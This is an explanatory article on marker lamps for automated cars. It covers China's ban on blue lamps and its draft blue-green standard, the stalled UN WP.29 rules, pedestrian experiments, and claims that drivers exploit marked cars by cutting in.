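China barred blue lamps on newly certified passenger cars from 27 July 2026. The lamps don't meet the colour limits in the national lighting standard, according to Gasgoo's *External Driver-Assistance Indicator Lights Banned for Failing to Meet China's National Standards* (2026). Existing cars are apparently unaffected.

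On 20 October, China's industry ministry published a draft standard for blue-green marker lamps. The lamps would be optional on cars with Level 3 automation or higher and forbidden on all others, according to 消费日报's *智驾“小蓝灯”迎来新国标 拟启用“蓝绿色”标志灯 新标准建议自2028年1月1日起实施* (2026). They would switch on and off automatically, with no manual control, according to 每日经济新闻's *智驾“小蓝灯”迎来国标，拟启用“蓝绿色”标志灯* (2026). The ministry is taking comments until 19 December and proposes a start date of 1 January 2028. The draft was not yet in force in late November, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026).

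The draft would also ban lamps from displaying text, apart from illuminated logos, or forming faces with expressions. A car could therefore use a lamp to show that it was driving itself, but not to display the word "Braking" or a smile. In an interview with National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), Wang Yu of the China Association of Productivity Promotion Centers argued that the lamp should show who is responsible for driving, not advertise a feature.

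### The United Nations draft

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) writes rules that many countries apply to new cars. Its lighting group discussed marker lamps in October 2025. The chair and the experts from France, Japan and the European parts suppliers' association wanted the lamps to be visible from every side, for pedestrians and other road users as well as the police, according to the session report quoted with SAE International's *SAE J3134 Automated Driving System (ADS) marker lamp* (2025). Japan also wanted the lamp rules ready by mid-2026, when the UN expected to finish its main regulation on automated driving.

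The main regulation now exists as No. 185, but the lamp rules do not yet exist. Their drafters have gone back and forth on how much to require. The June specifications made front and rear lamps mandatory. A new draft by GTB in September set requirements only for vehicles that have the lamps, and tentatively stated that countries could prohibit them. A task force was due to discuss comments on that draft on 26 November, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the UN's papers.

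Several practical questions have held up the work. In July, GlobalAutoRegs' *AV signalling* (2026) listed some that the task force had put to governments, including whether the lamps should cover agricultural vehicles and whether they are useful on parked vehicles. Another difficulty is how to mark trailers behind self-driving lorries. GTB has suggested foldable reflective markers, which any trailer could carry because they need no wiring. But the markers would be wrong if a person took over the driving and nobody folded them away.

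### What marking could achieve

The lamps are most clearly useful to police. An officer who sees a lit lamp can see why the driver isn't watching the road, and may not need to stop the car. But under the Chinese draft, the lamp would be the same at Level 3 and Level 4, so an officer who saw a sleeping driver still wouldn't know whether the car might need that person to take over.

Police can infer from an unlit lamp that a person is driving only if every self-driving car has a lamp. Where lamps are optional, as in California, a distracted driver in a car with no light showing might be breaking the law or might be in a self-driving car without a lamp. This is a good argument for making lamps mandatory, although it would matter less if police could check a car's status in another way.

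In its analysis, the California committee argues that drivers and pedestrians who see the lamp will know not to look for eye contact or other cues from the person in the driver's seat. The benefit to pedestrians was small in July 2025 because Drive Pilot, the only Level 3 system then on sale in California, worked only in daylight, at less than 40 miles per hour, and on highways, where there are few pedestrians.

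Supporters also hope the lamps will make people more comfortable with automated cars. That would be useful to carmakers, but it isn't a safety benefit in itself.

### Experiments with marked and unmarked cars

The lamp's effect is hard to isolate because self-driving cars often differ from ordinary ones in several ways at once. *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024) separated some of these differences in an experiment with videos of an approaching car. The researchers created five versions:

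1. an ordinary car with a visible driver;
2. a car with no driver and no markings;
3. the same driverless car with text identifying it as automated;
4. the labelled car with a conspicuous sensor on the roof;
5. the car with the label, the sensor and a display on the grille.

Each version appeared in two videos, one where the car gave way and one where it did not, making ten in total. The researchers studied how pedestrians perceived the car, where they looked and what they decided. Comparing the second and third versions shows what the label adds when there is no driver, while comparing the first and third would mix the label's effect with that of removing the driver. The title gives the general conclusion, that some explicit cues do not help. The experiment is only indirect evidence about turquoise lamps, because people can read a text label but have to learn what a colour means.

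Any effect on pedestrians may be small, because they go mostly by a car's movement even when it seems to have no driver.

Tran and colleagues found 28 publications that distinguished automated from manual driving, typically to study pedestrians' behaviour and trust. They did not combine results across the field statistically because researchers had measured outcomes with the same name in different ways. The focus on pedestrians leaves a gap, since the main fear about marker lamps is that drivers might cut in front of a car they expect to brake.

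### Do people exploit a marked car?

When SAE recommended the lamps in 2019, it knew people had warned that the lamps might attract deliberate interference from road users who wanted to test the system, according to the California committee's analysis.

The most direct claim that this happens comes from the state-affiliated China Automotive Standardization Research Institute, which said, according to Sixth Tone, that other drivers were more likely to cut off or tailgate cars with the blue lights. Zeng Qinglin, general manager of the car brand Yijing, wrote that drivers cut in deliberately because they assume the system will brake, and that the sudden braking startles the person in the car. The institute also said the lights can cause glare at night and distract people. Some carmakers had built them into the indicators, which could then glow blue.

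These claims are plausible, but the report gives no counts or comparison with unmarked cars. The driver assistance itself could explain some of the cutting in. If it stays two seconds behind the car ahead and most human drivers stay one second behind, it leaves a gap of about 56 metres at 100 kilometres per hour, while they leave about 28. Drivers who want to change lanes tend to choose the larger gap whether or not they notice a lamp. The cars also had Level 2 systems, so the results may differ for cars that drive themselves.

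A Chinese survey presented to the UN task force in November points the other way. It covered 4,865 people in 26 provinces, and 83.6 percent supported fitting the lamps, although only 26.1 percent would accept a higher car price. Their answers about self-driving cars suggested caution:

| Road users | Response to a self-driving car | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Hesitated | 72.3% |
| Drivers | Would change lanes to keep away | 64.0% |
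| Cyclists | Would slow down | 78.1% |

People may not behave as they say they will in surveys, and few would admit that they plan to cut in. A small minority could also cause most of the trouble. If 300 drivers pass a marked car in an hour and 1 percent of them exploit it, the car will have to brake for three of them. Widespread caution also causes problems, because hesitation delays people and extra lane changes bring risks.

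People have interfered with cars they recognised as driverless. Activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis with traffic cones, and Tran and colleagues cite research on "griefing", in which people deliberately bother automated cars. These cases show that some people will take advantage of a cautious car. But robotaxis are recognisable without a lamp, so the cases don't show how much more often people would interfere with a private car because its lamp was on.

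Researchers could measure this by driving the same car on the same roads with the lamp randomly on or off. Suppose other drivers cut in five times an hour with it off and six times with it on. If the cut-ins are independent, about 86 hours of driving in each condition would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. California's two-year pilot could have included such a comparison, but the committee's analysis of the bill reports no results from the pilot.
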